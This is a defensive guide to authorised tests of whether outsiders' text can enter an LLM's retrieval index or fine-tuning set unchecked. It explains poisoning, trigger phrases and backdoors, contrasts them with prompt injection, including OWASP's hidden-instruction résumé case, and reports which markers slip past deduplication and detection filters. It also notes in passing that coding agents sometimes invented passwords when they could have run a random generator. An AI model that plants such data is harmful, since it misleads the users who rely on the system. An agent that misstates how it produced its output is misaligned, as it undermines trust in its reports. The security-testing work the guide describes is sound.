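# Testing whether user content can enter an LLM's retrieval index or fine-tuning data unchecked

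## What the test asks and how text gets into an AI system

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. Many products that run on them also depend on text added after this initial training. A customer-service assistant may look up answers in help articles, old support tickets and forum posts, and a company may train its model further on conversations with its users. People outside the company write much of that material.

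A test for unvalidated ingestion establishes whether an AI system can retrieve or learn from an outsider's text without an effective check on the text's source, content or reach. An authorised tester submits a harmless document through a channel that outsiders use, then looks for it further inside the system. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), part of the security non-profit's list of ten leading risks for LLM applications, advises developers to validate every document before adding it to a knowledge base. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes an early case, in which the security firm found four issues in an open-source chatbot that could lead to problems including poisoned output and inaccurate ingestion of documents.

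### From a document to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the language model with the question. AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base*, the documentation for Amazon's hosted version, lists connectors for the company wiki Confluence, for shared files in SharePoint, OneDrive and Google Drive, and for web pages that a crawler collects. Each of these is an ingestion route, a way for text to get from a source into the store, and anyone who can edit a page at the source can write text that the connector will copy. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* gives the simple example of a crawler that copies a public website, including anything someone else has planted there.

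A parser then extracts the text from each file, sometimes including text a human reader would not see, such as the white text on a white background in OWASP's example of a résumé. Next, software cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and to hand to a model. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 400 of which overlap with the neighbouring chunk. With these defaults, a sentence in the middle of a long document usually appears in two chunks. Two sentences more than 800 tokens apart never share a chunk, so a search may return either without the other.

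An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OpenAI gives the example of the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, so it scores 0% on keyword overlap, but it scores 65% on vector similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on vectors. Some systems use hybrid search, which combines the two measures. The difference matters to testers who use rare phrases, because a keyword search matches an invented word exactly, while an embedding model may have little meaning to encode.

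The software writes the vectors to the retrieval index, the searchable store of chunks, but not always immediately. On Amazon's service, additions, edits and deletions in a data source generally reach the index only after someone runs a sync, although some sources allow direct ingestion.

These steps can happen long before anyone asks a question. When a user asks one, the system embeds it too, compares it with the stored vectors and takes the closest chunks. OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default and 50 at most. Depending on the settings, the system may also rewrite the question before searching, restrict the search to certain files or drop chunks below a minimum score. It then puts the remaining chunks in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model answers using those chunks and what it learned in training.

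Amazon's four ingestion steps are parsing, chunking, embedding and writing to the index, and none of them includes a check on whether the text should be there. The operator has to add an admission check, which is any control over whether a submitted text may enter, who may submit it, and what reach it has.

### From a conversation to a trained model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a comparatively small collection of examples, the fine-tuning set, which may include logged conversations and user ratings. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a common sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first train the model to imitate ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If a product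 reuses its own traffic for training, outsiders can influence each step, because a logged conversation may become an example to imitate, a thumbs-down may become a comparison, and a user's question may become a prompt in the final step.

Text goes through more steps to reach fine-tuning data than to reach a retrieval index, and more of it is removed. A team collects the raw material, filters out private data, abuse and broken records, and removes duplicates and near-duplicates. Often it then samples from what remains. If the team draws 10,000 conversations at random from 200,000, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being chosen. The team then trains the model and evaluates it before release, which may come weeks or months later. A duplicate filter or a random sample can keep a planted text out, but neither is an admission check, because neither considers who wrote the text.

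Microsoft's Tay chatbot is the best-known case of a system that learned from strangers with too few checks. In 2016 it updated in real time from its exchanges with Twitter users, and according to NIST it was offline again in less than 24 hours. NIST's other real-world cases, attempted attacks on Gmail's spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, also involved systems that kept learning from user submissions. These examples are old, and NIST considers such attacks difficult in practice because they require control over the training process, but a company that trains on its users' conversations gives them a small share of that control by design.

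### Poisoning, trigger phrases and backdoors

Poisoning means placing text in an index or training set to change what a system says or does, though usage varies. NIST's glossary limits the word to interference with training, yet the same document has an entry on knowledge base poisoning, which it puts in a different class of attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to malicious content inserted into a document store before retrieval. The broader sense fits a test that covers both indexes and training sets.

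A trigger phrase is a rare phrase that retrieves the planted document or sets off the trained response when it appears in a later query or input. When the response comes from training, the model has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until the trigger appears and then does what the attacker chose. The first such attack that NIST lists, BadNets in 2017, involved image classifiers that mislabelled any picture with a small added patch. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since a common one would disrupt the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. In a RAG system, planted documents, sometimes just one, can have a similar effect without changing the model, because the link between phrase and response is in the index.

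Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give this a formal definition. Let D be the original collection of documents and P the set of planted ones, so that the collection after insertion is

D′ = D ∪ P.

Let Q be the set of all possible queries and T the set of triggers. The trigger queries are those that contain at least one trigger:

Q_T = { q ∈ Q : t occurs in q for some t ∈ T }.

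Write R(q; D′) for the documents that the retriever returns from D′ for the query q. The poisoning succeeds for a trigger query q* if

R(q*; D′) ∩ P ≠ ∅,

which means that the results include at least one planted document. In plain terms, no question could bring back a planted document before the insertion, because there was none to bring back. Afterwards a question with a trigger in it does so, and a question without a trigger gets its usual results.

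The triggers in this definition are common words from the attacker's chosen topic, since an attacker may want to reach as many people as possible. A tester instead wants a phrase so rare that no real user will type it. Under this definition, an attack also succeeds once the attacker's text is retrieved, regardless of what the model then writes.

The definition assumes that the adversary has already injected documents, turning D into D′. A test for unvalidated ingestion checks whether a stranger with a ticket form or a wiki account can actually do this in a particular system. Research has studied this step more from the attacking side. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 papers mainly about attacks concern poisoning before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defences concern protecting the document store at that point. These counts are weak evidence of what companies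 actually do, but a tester should not assume that an established control is in place.

### A harmless version of the same structure

A probe document is a harmless document that an authorised tester submits and that pairs a trigger phrase with a marker. The marker is a unique harmless string or invented fact whose later appearance shows that the document got in. For example, a tester posts a short note in a product forum about the Quillmere kettle, which does not exist, and gives its descaling interval as 417 days. "Quillmere kettle" is the trigger phrase and the interval is the marker. If the company's assistant later answers a question about the Quillmere kettle with 417 days, the figure very probably came from the note. An attacker would do the same, but with a fraudulent payment address or a false safety instruction in place of the interval.

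Since the 1990s, people have tested antivirus software with a harmless file instead of a real virus. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR therefore publishes a file of 68 printable characters that most scanners treat as if it were a virus. Running the file only displays a line of text that identifies it.

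Probe documents have the same limits as that file. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, the anti-malware industry's testing-standards organisation, describes the file as an installation check. A detection shows that the scanner is installed and active, but does not prove that it is configured properly or would detect any real virus. Similarly, a rejected probe document shows that something stopped that document, but does not show how the route would treat a hostile one.

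Scanners react to the EICAR file because their makers chose to support it, but no such convention covers probe documents. A filter that looks for hostile text should let a harmless note about a kettle through. So if a probe document arrives, the tester knows that the route is open to outsiders, but needs separate evidence, such as a log entry or a reviewer's decision, to tell whether any control checked the document on the way.

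Teaching filters to recognise probe documents and let them through would be the wrong way to close this gap. AMTSO describes a worm that began with the EICAR characters, which led many scanners to report it as the EICAR test file. EICAR and the antivirus vendors tightened the definition in 2003, and a valid file may now contain only blank space after the 68 characters, up to a total of 128 characters.

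### Four stages of entry

"The document got in" can mean several things, and the stages of entry separate them.

| Stage | Retrieval index | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The form, wiki or upload page takes the document | The service logs the conversation or rating |
| Stored | At least one chunk sits in the index | An example with the marker sits in the set |
| Used | A search returns the chunk for someone | A training run includes the example |
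| Effective | The marker appears in an answer | The trained model produces the marker |

A document can stop at any of these points, so reaching each one supports a different claim about the system. A wiki page may be accepted on Monday but not reach the index until a sync on Friday. A stored chunk may never rank high enough for a search to return it, and a model may receive a chunk but leave it out of the answer. Arzanipour and colleagues formally define success as reaching the third stage, retrieval. A tester who watches only the answers sees only the fourth stage, and may miss a route that is open through the first three.

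### The difference from prompt-injection testing

In a prompt injection attack, someone slips instructions into the text a model receives. NIST explains that this works because an LLM has no separate channels for data and instructions. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions in a document or web page that the system will later read. To test for prompt injection, people give the system planted instructions and judge whether the model obeys and how much harm would follow. A probe document contains no instructions, and whether the model obeys has no bearing on whether the document entered the retrieval index or fine-tuning data.

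OWASP's résumé example shows how the two problems can occur in one incident. The recruitment system took in a résumé with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate, and the model then followed it. Training the model to ignore such instructions would fix the second problem, but the system would still take in the hidden text. A planted falsehood doesn't need an instruction at all. If an outsider changes the refund period in a support wiki, a model that ignores every planted command will probably still repeat the wrong period, because the system is designed to answer from its documents. More generally, Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected prompts or aligning the model can reduce harm once retrieved text reaches the model, but does not by itself prevent the store from being poisoned.

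In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a sister project, testers first put a test document through the real pipeline and confirm that retrieval returns it, and only then check whether the model acts on it. A tester who skips the first step and sees no reaction cannot tell whether the model resisted the planted text or never received it.

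## Listing the routes in and agreeing the rules of the test

A tester can only submit a probe document through a route that somebody has listed. The people who run the model may not know every route, because text can reach an index from systems they never look at. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) is a paper on diagnosing software faults with a model that reads internal repair instructions. In its threat model, the attacker edits a wiki or a repository of instructions, or gets text into the tickets and incident reports that a pipeline indexes, without ever touching the computer that runs the model.

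### The route inventory

The retrieval routes to list are uploaded files, support tickets, wikis, shared drives, crawled web pages and feeds from partner companies. The training routes are logged chats, ratings and the work of annotators, the people a company pays to label or write examples. For example, the training sources in *How do you use personal data in model training*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, include public web pages, datasets from commercial partners, data from users and crowd workers, and chats that users allow the company to use.

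For each route, the tester records who can write to it, which checks the operator claims to run, how often the system reads from it, where the text ends up and who can then see it.

Information about write permissions has to come from the source system, because the search software may not record it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a widely used library for vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may add one. People who write to the source indirectly also count as writers, such as a customer whose email becomes a ticket.

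The tester records each check as a claim, with the name of whoever described it, until the test shows that it works. A virus scan on an upload page is a real control, but it will not catch a false repair instruction in a malware-free PDF.

A system may read new text, deletions and permission changes from the same route at different intervals. Microsoft offers connectors that copy content from services such as Confluence and Salesforce into Microsoft 365. Their incremental crawls pick up changed items but leave deleted ones in the index until a full crawl removes them. Permission changes also used to wait for a full crawl, but Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) describes more frequent updates. Because this behavior can change, an inventory of routes needs a date.

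Ratings are the hardest route to trace. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes work on a chatbot already in production, reports that a model trained to predict thumbs-up votes favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped optimising for the votes directly and used them as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. A rating used this way can help decide which text the model learns from without adding any text itself. Text can also move from one route to another. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, the company's training data excludes raw content from connectors such as Google Drive, but may include text that a user copies from there into a chat.

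Indexed content may be visible to people who could not see the original. According to Microsoft, if an administrator sets a Microsoft connection to allow everyone, all users in the organisation can see the indexed items, whatever the permissions at the source.

A complete inventory is realistic for a fixed collection, where operators know the sources in advance and limit write access. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) contrasts such collections with the open web, where agents read what strangers post. Nobody can list everyone who posts there, so the inventory can only record that the route exists.

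### A support assistant with seven routes

Brindlecote is an invented company that makes kitchen appliances. Its support assistant answers customers on the website, and a staff version draws on more documents. Six routes lead into the retrieval index, and one leads from rated chats into the fine-tuning set.

| Route | Who can write | Checks claimed | How often read | Where the text ends up | Who can see it |
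|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload page for repair guides | Any customer with an account | Virus scan, PDF files only | Within minutes | Index | Customers and staff |
| Support tickets | Anyone with an email address | An agent closes the ticket, software removes personal details | Every night | Index | Staff |
| Staff wiki | 300 employees, 20 contractors | Page history, no review before publication | Every hour | Index | Staff |
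| Shared drive of manuals | Product team, outside translation agency | Folder permissions | Changes every night, full crawl on Sundays | Index | Customers and staff |
| Crawled product forum | Anyone who registers | Moderators remove reported posts | Full crawl on Sundays | Index | Customers and staff |
| Parts feed | Staff at 14 suppliers | Format check, supply contracts | Every six hours | Index | Customers and staff |
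| Rated chats | Anyone who uses the assistant | Privacy filter, duplicate removal, annotators read a sample | Monthly export, quarterly training | Fine-tuning set | Everyone, through the trained model |

About 40,000 chats with a thumbs-up pass the filters each quarter, and Brindlecote draws 4,000 of them at random for training.

Several of these checks have little to do with whether a text belongs in the index. A support agent closes a ticket when the customer's problem is over, whether or not anyone has checked the customer's statements. Folder permissions limit who can write to the shared drive, but the translation agency has write access. The interviews for the inventory also show that two routes are linked, because support staff sometimes paste useful forum answers into the wiki, where a stranger's text then appears under an employee's name.

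### Five layers and the coverage rule

OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test (an authorised attack) of a RAG system into five layers. The right-hand column applies them to a probe on Brindlecote's forum.

| Layer | What testers examine | Question about the forum probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Connector logins, file parsers, handling of malicious files | Does the crawler accept a post from a new account? |
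| Indexing | Chunking, embedding, write access to the index, caches | Do its chunks reach the index? |
| Retrieval | Permissions at query time, separation between customers, ranking | Does a search from another account return one? |
| Prompt assembly | How the software labels retrieved text and separates it from instructions | Does the prompt identify the text as a forum post? |
| Output | Injected instructions, leaks of sensitive data, effects on software that displays the answer | Does the marker appear in the answer? |

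A test for unvalidated ingestion mostly examines the first three layers. Xu and colleagues treat poisoning before retrieval as a single attack surface, but separating ingestion from indexing makes failures easier to diagnose. If the crawler rejects one post and the embedding software crashes on another, neither appears in a search, but only the rejected post may have failed a check.

Before the test starts, both sides agree which sources, search settings and permission boundaries it must at least cover, and on what scale. The tester then reports anything left out. OWASP AI Exchange states that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". The report should list untested routes separately from those that admitted a probe, because their safety is unknown. At Brindlecote, the outside platform that hosts the parts feed has not consented by the start date, so the tester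 reports the feed as untested.

These layers cover only RAG. OWASP has a separate AI Testing Guide with one test for fine-tuning poisoning and another for poisoned training sets. Brindlecote's plan therefore gives the rated chats their own coverage line, from export through filtering and sampling to training.

### Permission and prerequisites

Testers need written permission before they start, even though the probes are harmless. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* still provides a usable outline for the test plan. The plan should settle the scope, who may test, the practical arrangements, how to handle sensitive data and how to respond to an incident. It should also list the systems that are off limits and the activities the organisation forbids.

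The guide identifies systems by network address. An ingestion test needs a list of routes, accounts, indexes and training sets instead, with a limit on the number of probes. Brindlecote allows ten probe documents on each index route and 40 rated chats. Its lawyers also review the plan, because a tester who searches tickets and chat logs for a marker may see customers' personal data.

AppSec Labs' *Retrieval, Context and Data Poisoning*, a security firm's catalogue of tests, lists what the firm needs from a client:

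- two accounts with access to different data
- write access to at least one indexed source
- a view of what the system retrieved for a given answer, or the operator's help in getting one
- a non-production index that the client can rebuild afterwards.

For poisoning tests, it also requires the operator to agree to the planting. The test needs two accounts, one to submit the probe and the other to look for it. With a single account, a tester could mistake a private upload that only its author can retrieve for a route to every user.

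The tester's write access should match what an attacker could realistically get, such as the ability to edit a wiki or comment on a ticket. If Brindlecote gave the tester a forum moderator's account, the tester's posts might skip checks that apply to new members. Exempting the test accounts from filters would cause the same problem. NIST allows administrators to set monitoring tools to ignore testers' traffic where that suits the test's goals, but doing so here could disable some of the checks being tested.

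Warning staff in advance can also distort the result, since they sometimes tighten settings during a test and loosen them afterwards. Brindlecote gives the test dates to its heads of security and support but not to the forum moderators.

### Full access and outside-only access

With full access, a tester can read ingestion logs, query the index directly and search the fine-tuning set for a marker. They can then confirm each stage of entry separately and check whether any control examined the probe. If the probe does not get through, they can find where it stopped.

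A tester with outside-only access has just the public forms and the assistant's answers, but can still discover some routes. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, an entry in the research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, explains that public documentation or the system's own references to its sources can reveal them. If the marker submitted through one of these routes later appears in an answer to the second account, the tester has strong evidence that the text reached the index or the fine-tuning data.

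An outside tester learns much less if the marker doesn't appear, because the document could have stopped at any stage of entry. Even with a positive result, the tester can't tell whether a reviewer approved the text. The uncertainty is greater still for rated chats, because the tester may wait months for a new model without knowing whether the random draw picked the chat.

The two kinds of access work well in sequence. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises NIST's advice to test from outside first, so that testers don't pick up inside information that an attacker might lack. Brindlecote's tester chooses where and how to submit the probes using only what an outsider could learn, and opens the logs afterwards. Records can also show what probes miss. The wiki's settings show that no page needs approval, whereas a probe shows only that one page went through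 without it.

### Stricter rules for production training

Brindlecote can delete a probe from its index and confirm, usually within a week or so, that it has gone, but deleting an example from a fine-tuning set does not change a model already trained on it. Models do not store text like a database, as Anthropic explains in its guidance on privacy requests, so there is no entry to erase. The dependable remedies are to return to a version from before the training run or to train again without the example. Returning to the old version also loses the run's other improvements.

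An operator can restrict an indexed document to test accounts, but a newly trained model may serve every customer. Ratings alone can also change what a model presents as fact. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user could teach invented facts to a seven-billion-parameter model by prompting and voting in hundreds of interactions. In the experiments with imaginary entities, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. Brindlecote's 40 chats could make up at most 1% of its training set, but that is limited reassurance, because Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share.

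Brindlecote therefore allows probes into the production fine-tuning set but never into a production training run. The tester searches for the markers in the monthly exports and the final sample, and the data team removes them and confirms this in writing before training begins. Anyone who wants to test whether a model would learn a marker trains a separate copy that no customer can reach. If a probe were missed, Brindlecote could use chain-of-custody records, which show where data came from and who handled it, to trace which models had used the export. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* lists chain of custody and reproducible pipelines among its measures against malicious training of AI agents.

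### Staging copies and other people's systems

A staging copy is a duplicate of the live system that a company keeps for testing. Using one limits the damage from mistakes, but NIST warns that the copy usually differs from the live system in ways that can hide vulnerabilities. Differences outside the software may also affect an ingestion test, since a staging forum probably has no moderators. Brindlecote's solution is a second index that the live connectors feed and only test accounts can search. Once the tester has shown that removal works in this second index, one probe per route may enter the live index. The forum post is public whichever index it enters.

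NIST says that if another organisation owns part of the system, that organisation usually has to consent in writing as well. Similarly, a company cannot authorise test posts on an encyclopaedia or hobby site that the crawler reads but someone else owns, and other crawlers might copy the text before the tester could remove it. The company can instead add a page on its own domain to the crawler's list. This tests how the crawler treats new text, but not who can edit the third-party site.

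Testers can also spread markers by accident if they draft probes in another company's public chatbot, and those markers may then no longer identify a single route. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, allow the company to train on material a user has given feedback on, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) sets a five-year retention period for new or resumed chats when users allow training.

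### Stopping the test and proving removal

If an incident occurs, NIST advises testers to stop work on the affected systems until the organisation has dealt with it and approved a restart. Brindlecote's plan lists the events that stop the test:

- a real customer's question retrieves a probe
- an employee acts on one
- a probe turns up in a system outside the plan
- the data team brings a training run forward
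- the tester finds signs of a real attacker.

One named person on each side can stop the test at any time.

The tester records every probe in a register before submitting it. Each entry holds the exact text, the trigger phrase and marker, the route, the account, the submission time and the document's address or ID. The tester later adds where the probe appeared and when it was gone from each place. The register also lists withheld markers, which the tester makes in the same way but never submits. The register must stay off the wiki, the shared drive and the ticket system. If a colleague saved it to the drive, that night's crawl could put every marker into the index, including the withheld ones.

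To prove removal, the tester deletes the document at its source, waits for a crawl that handles deletions, looks up the document in the index and repeats the question from the second account. OWASP AI Exchange also tells testers to check any retrieval cache, where the system may keep recent results. On Microsoft's service, an administrator can enter an item's ID to see whether it is still indexed and when it was last refreshed. Microsoft warns that its service may be slow to detect deletions and encourages administrators to schedule crawls less than 14 days apart. Brindlecote's nightly crawl of the shared drive reads only changes, so the tester has to wait until Sunday to prove removal for that route. A probe that is still in the index after that is a separate finding.

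The register also needs an entry for backups, because restoring an old copy of the index could bring a probe back. For the rated chats, the data team checks the original logs, the monthly exports, the final sample and any files it sent to annotators. The test accounts close last, since the tester needs them for the final searches.

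## Writing harmless probe documents that can be traced

The probes must be written before a tester can fill in the register. Each probe must be harmless to anyone who reads it and traceable to a single submission, even if it turns up somewhere unexpected.

### The parts of a probe document

A probe document consists of ordinary text that suits the route, a trigger phrase, a marker, and a short code for the route and date. This is a complete one for Brindlecote's product forum:

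> Colour match for a Dravelmoor bread bin
>
> I keep a Dravelmoor bread bin beside my toaster and wanted a tea towel in the same green. According to the label underneath, the Dravelmoor bread bin has the colour code H4WW9C2T4GZB. The nearest towel I found was a shade darker, but it looks fine from across the kitchen. My notes are under FOR-07DEC-02.

The trigger phrase is "Dravelmoor bread bin", an invented product, and the marker is its colour code, FOR-07DEC-02. The code stands for the second probe the tester posted on the forum on 7 December. Later, the tester will ask the assistant for the colour code of the Dravelmoor bread bin.

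The surrounding text should look like other content on the same route. A support ticket would be a short question about the bread bin, and a wiki page a note to colleagues. For the rated chats, the tester would mention the bread bin and its colour code in a conversation and give the answer a thumbs-up. Text in the wrong form can fail for reasons that have little to do with admission. The format check on the parts feed would probably reject a chatty paragraph from anyone, even a trusted supplier.

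Nobody can buy a Dravelmoor bread bin, so a wrong colour code for it can't lead anyone to order the wrong part. The post also contains no instructions to a model, no personal details and no advice about repairs, food or money.

The marker is enough to find the right entry in the register, but the route code helps someone who comes across the text without the register. If Brindlecote's support staff pasted the post into the wiki, the reference in the copy would still begin with FOR. The code can't replace the marker, because anyone who has seen one code could guess the next. Each probe also needs its own trigger phrase and marker. If the forum and wiki probes shared them, an answer containing them would not show which route was open.

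### Random strings and chance matches

The colour code is a random string of twelve characters from a 32-symbol alphabet: the ten digits and the capital letters except I, L, O and U, which people easily misread or which can spell unfortunate words. Since 32 is 2⁵, each character contributes five bits, and the whole marker has

12 × 5 = 60 bits.

That makes 2⁶⁰ possible markers, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Suppose a collection has ten billion positions at which a twelve-character string could begin. A randomly drawn marker matches the text at any one position with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁶⁰, so the expected number of chance matches is at most

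10¹⁰ ÷ 2⁶⁰ ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 9 in a billion. This calculation assumes nothing about the text in the collection, which may be as repetitive as it likes. It only requires that the tester drew the marker fairly and that nobody copied it into the collection by another path. Brindlecote's plan allows at most 100 probes, and even for all of them together the expected number stays below one in a million.

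Shorter markers are much weaker:

| Characters | Bits | Expected chance matches in ten billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | about 9,500 |
| 8 | 40 | about 0.009 |
| 12 | 60 | about 0.000000009 |

The figures are for exact matches. If the tester also accepts a twelve-character marker with one wrong character, perhaps because a scanner misread a page, 373 strings count as a match. The expected number then rises to about 3 in a million, which is still very low.

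A fair draw requires a proper random number generator, such as the one a password manager uses. Language models are a poor substitute. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. No password repeated a character, although about nine in ten fair twelve-character draws from 32 symbols would repeat one. Irregular also found that coding agents sometimes made up a password even though they could run a random number generator. A tester who has an agent prepare the markers should therefore check which method it used.

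One practical weakness of random strings is that they look out of place. Readers notice them and simple filters can remove them, according to *LexiMark* (2025), a paper on marking training text. Software that scans for leaked passwords may also flag them.

The second weakness appears at search time, because arbitrary codes and new names carry little meaning for semantic search to match. Google Cloud's *About hybrid search* warns that semantic search fails on arbitrary product numbers, new product names and company codenames, and Microsoft's *hybrid search overview* recommends keyword search for product codes and names. *FRAGATA* (2026), which describes a search system for 20 years of support tickets, notes the same limitation. The developers in *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) found that their embedding model effectively ignored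 rare words in some questions, blending them into the surrounding words. They added keyword search to reduce the problem.

A random string works well as a marker once it reaches the model. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) placed different kinds of marker among the examples in a model's prompt and tested how reliably the model's answers revealed the marker's presence. The markers included random hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F), rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west." The hexadecimal strings were among the most consistent.

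### Invented facts

An invented fact, such as the 417-day descaling interval of the Quillmere kettle, reads like ordinary text. Most research on such facts comes from copyright protection, where owners plant them in their documents to detect unauthorized use.

To build their watermark in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) picked a category, such as food or clothing, and had a language model invent a name for something in it. For each of several attributes, a model then listed 50 plausible values, and the researchers drew one at random. Their main example was the Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina with pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about the pie. Four lists of 50 values give 6.25 million possible pies, or between 22 and 23 bits of randomness.

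Cui and colleagues compared these documents with random strings and with copies of a fixed English passage. They placed each kind in a sample of ordinary training text and applied three filters. The first removed long passages that appeared in more than one document, and the second removed documents that closely resembled each other. They designed the third to find planted markers by looking for word sequences that were unusually frequent or unusually hard to predict.

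| Filter | Random strings | Copies of a fixed passage | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Passed | About half removed | Passed |
| Near-duplicates | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Designed to find markers | Detected | Detected | Passed |

The random strings passed the first filter because they were only ten characters long. An authorised tester does not need to get past the third kind of filter. If an operator's filter of that kind removes a probe, that is a result to report.

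The researchers then trained models on the documents. In a small model with 160 million parameters, the planted facts left a statistically significant trace at every document length once there were at least 256 documents, a number that made up less than 0.1% of the training data. Facts with more attributes left a stronger trace. More varied wording and a larger training set each weakened it slightly.

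They also continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 documents about the pie mixed into 100 million tokens of ordinary text. To measure what it had learned, they compared the planted fact with 1,000 control facts that gave the same pie other attributes, on a scale where anything below about −1.7 is significant. The result was −5.374, and −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. When they asked this model about the pie, it gave the planted attributes 76.5% of the time on average.

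A company's fine-tuning run may differ a lot from these experiments, and Cui and colleagues caution that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The number of documents matters only for the last stage of entry, when a trained model produces the marker. One document is enough to show that a route stores outsiders' text in the fine-tuning set.

*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval by planting documents about 50 invented things in each of four collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. The system searched purely by meaning and took the five closest results. Depending on the collection, the answers to 39 to 49 of the 50 questions about the planted facts matched them. A question about an invented drug also contains familiar words, such as "mechanism of action", that an embedding model can match, so this result need not contradict Google's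 warning about new product names. A trigger phrase should therefore combine the invented word with an ordinary one, as in "Dravelmoor bread bin", where a search by meaning can match "bread bin".

Inventing the whole product also makes false matches rare. Kwok and colleagues asked each system 200 questions before planting anything in it. At most 1% of the answers about invented things matched the planned fact by accident, compared with up to 29% for an older method that attaches false claims to real things, such as a new use for aspirin. The older method can also mislead real users, because a false claim about aspirin can surface whenever somebody asks about aspirin.

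Invented documents can still interfere with search in a small collection. When Kwok and colleagues placed 50 of them among 1,000 documents, the search results changed for about 10% of ordinary questions. Fewer final answers changed, but a tester with a small index should submit only a few probes.

Before using an invented name, the tester has to check that nobody else uses it. Kwok and colleagues relied on the language model to avoid real names and admit that they did no rigorous check. They suggest searching the web or a knowledge graph, a database of things and their relationships. A real bakery could easily sell a "Heritage Pie", for example. Brindlecote's tester searches the web, a trademark register and the company's own documents for "Dravelmoor", and asks the assistant about the bread bin before posting anything. The tester leaves the colour code out of the web searches because including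 it would reveal it to an outside company.

The forum post combines both approaches. The invented product makes the post readable and easier to find, and the random colour code lets testers calculate the probability of a chance match.

### Withheld markers and matched pairs

A withheld marker is useful only if it is as likely as a submitted one to appear by accident. The tester should therefore make all the markers in one batch and randomly choose which to submit. Choi and colleagues similarly included the marker in each run with a probability of one half, and the auditor had to judge from the output whether it had been included.

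Brindlecote's tester writes 20 complete probes for the forum, each with its own product, colour code and question for the assistant. A colleague draws ten for submission and keeps the list. The tester later searches for all 20 markers and asks all 20 questions without knowing which probes went in, so wishful thinking can't affect how the tester judges a doubtful match.

For random strings, the expected number of chance matches is already close to zero. If a withheld colour code turns up, the likely cause is a mistake, such as a search tool that accepts partial matches or a copy of the register on the shared drive. For invented facts, withheld markers measure how often the assistant guesses right, which the tester can't calculate. An assistant that knows nothing about a kettle may still suggest descaling it every 90 days, so 90 would have been a poor marker. The tester can also withhold other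 values for the same product, as Cui and colleagues did with their control facts. If the tester drew 417 from the numbers between 200 and 999, 388 and 742 could be drawn the same way and withheld.

To test a particular admission rule, the tester writes a matched pair of probes, as alike as possible except that one meets the rule and the other breaks it in a harmless way. If only the first gets in, the rule probably kept the second out. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a similar comparison into their test collection of 6,200 web pages, in which every page with a planted payload has a control page without one.

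Suppose Brindlecote's written rule for the shared drive admits manuals only from the product team and the translation agency. The tester writes two short manuals for invented products, matching them in format and length. On the same afternoon, the tester saves one through an agency account and tries to save the other through an ordinary employee's account that is not on the approved list. If the rule for support tickets is that only closed tickets enter the index, the tester asks an agent to close one of two tickets and leave the other open until after the nightly read.

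If the two texts in a pair are too similar, a duplicate filter may remove one of them. If the tester changed only the product name, colour code and reference in the bread bin post, about 88% of its characters would stay the same, and the near-duplicate filter that Cui and colleagues used removes anything above 80%. Two different texts of the same kind and length work better. With several pairs, the tester can toss a coin to choose which text goes through the approved source, so that the wording doesn't favour one route.

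Harmless pairs can test rules about source, format, date, topic or reach, but not rules against hostile content, because a document that breaks such a rule would not be harmless.

### How processing can destroy a probe

A probe can also disappear because ordinary software damaged it on the way. If the tester doesn't notice, the route looks better protected than it is.

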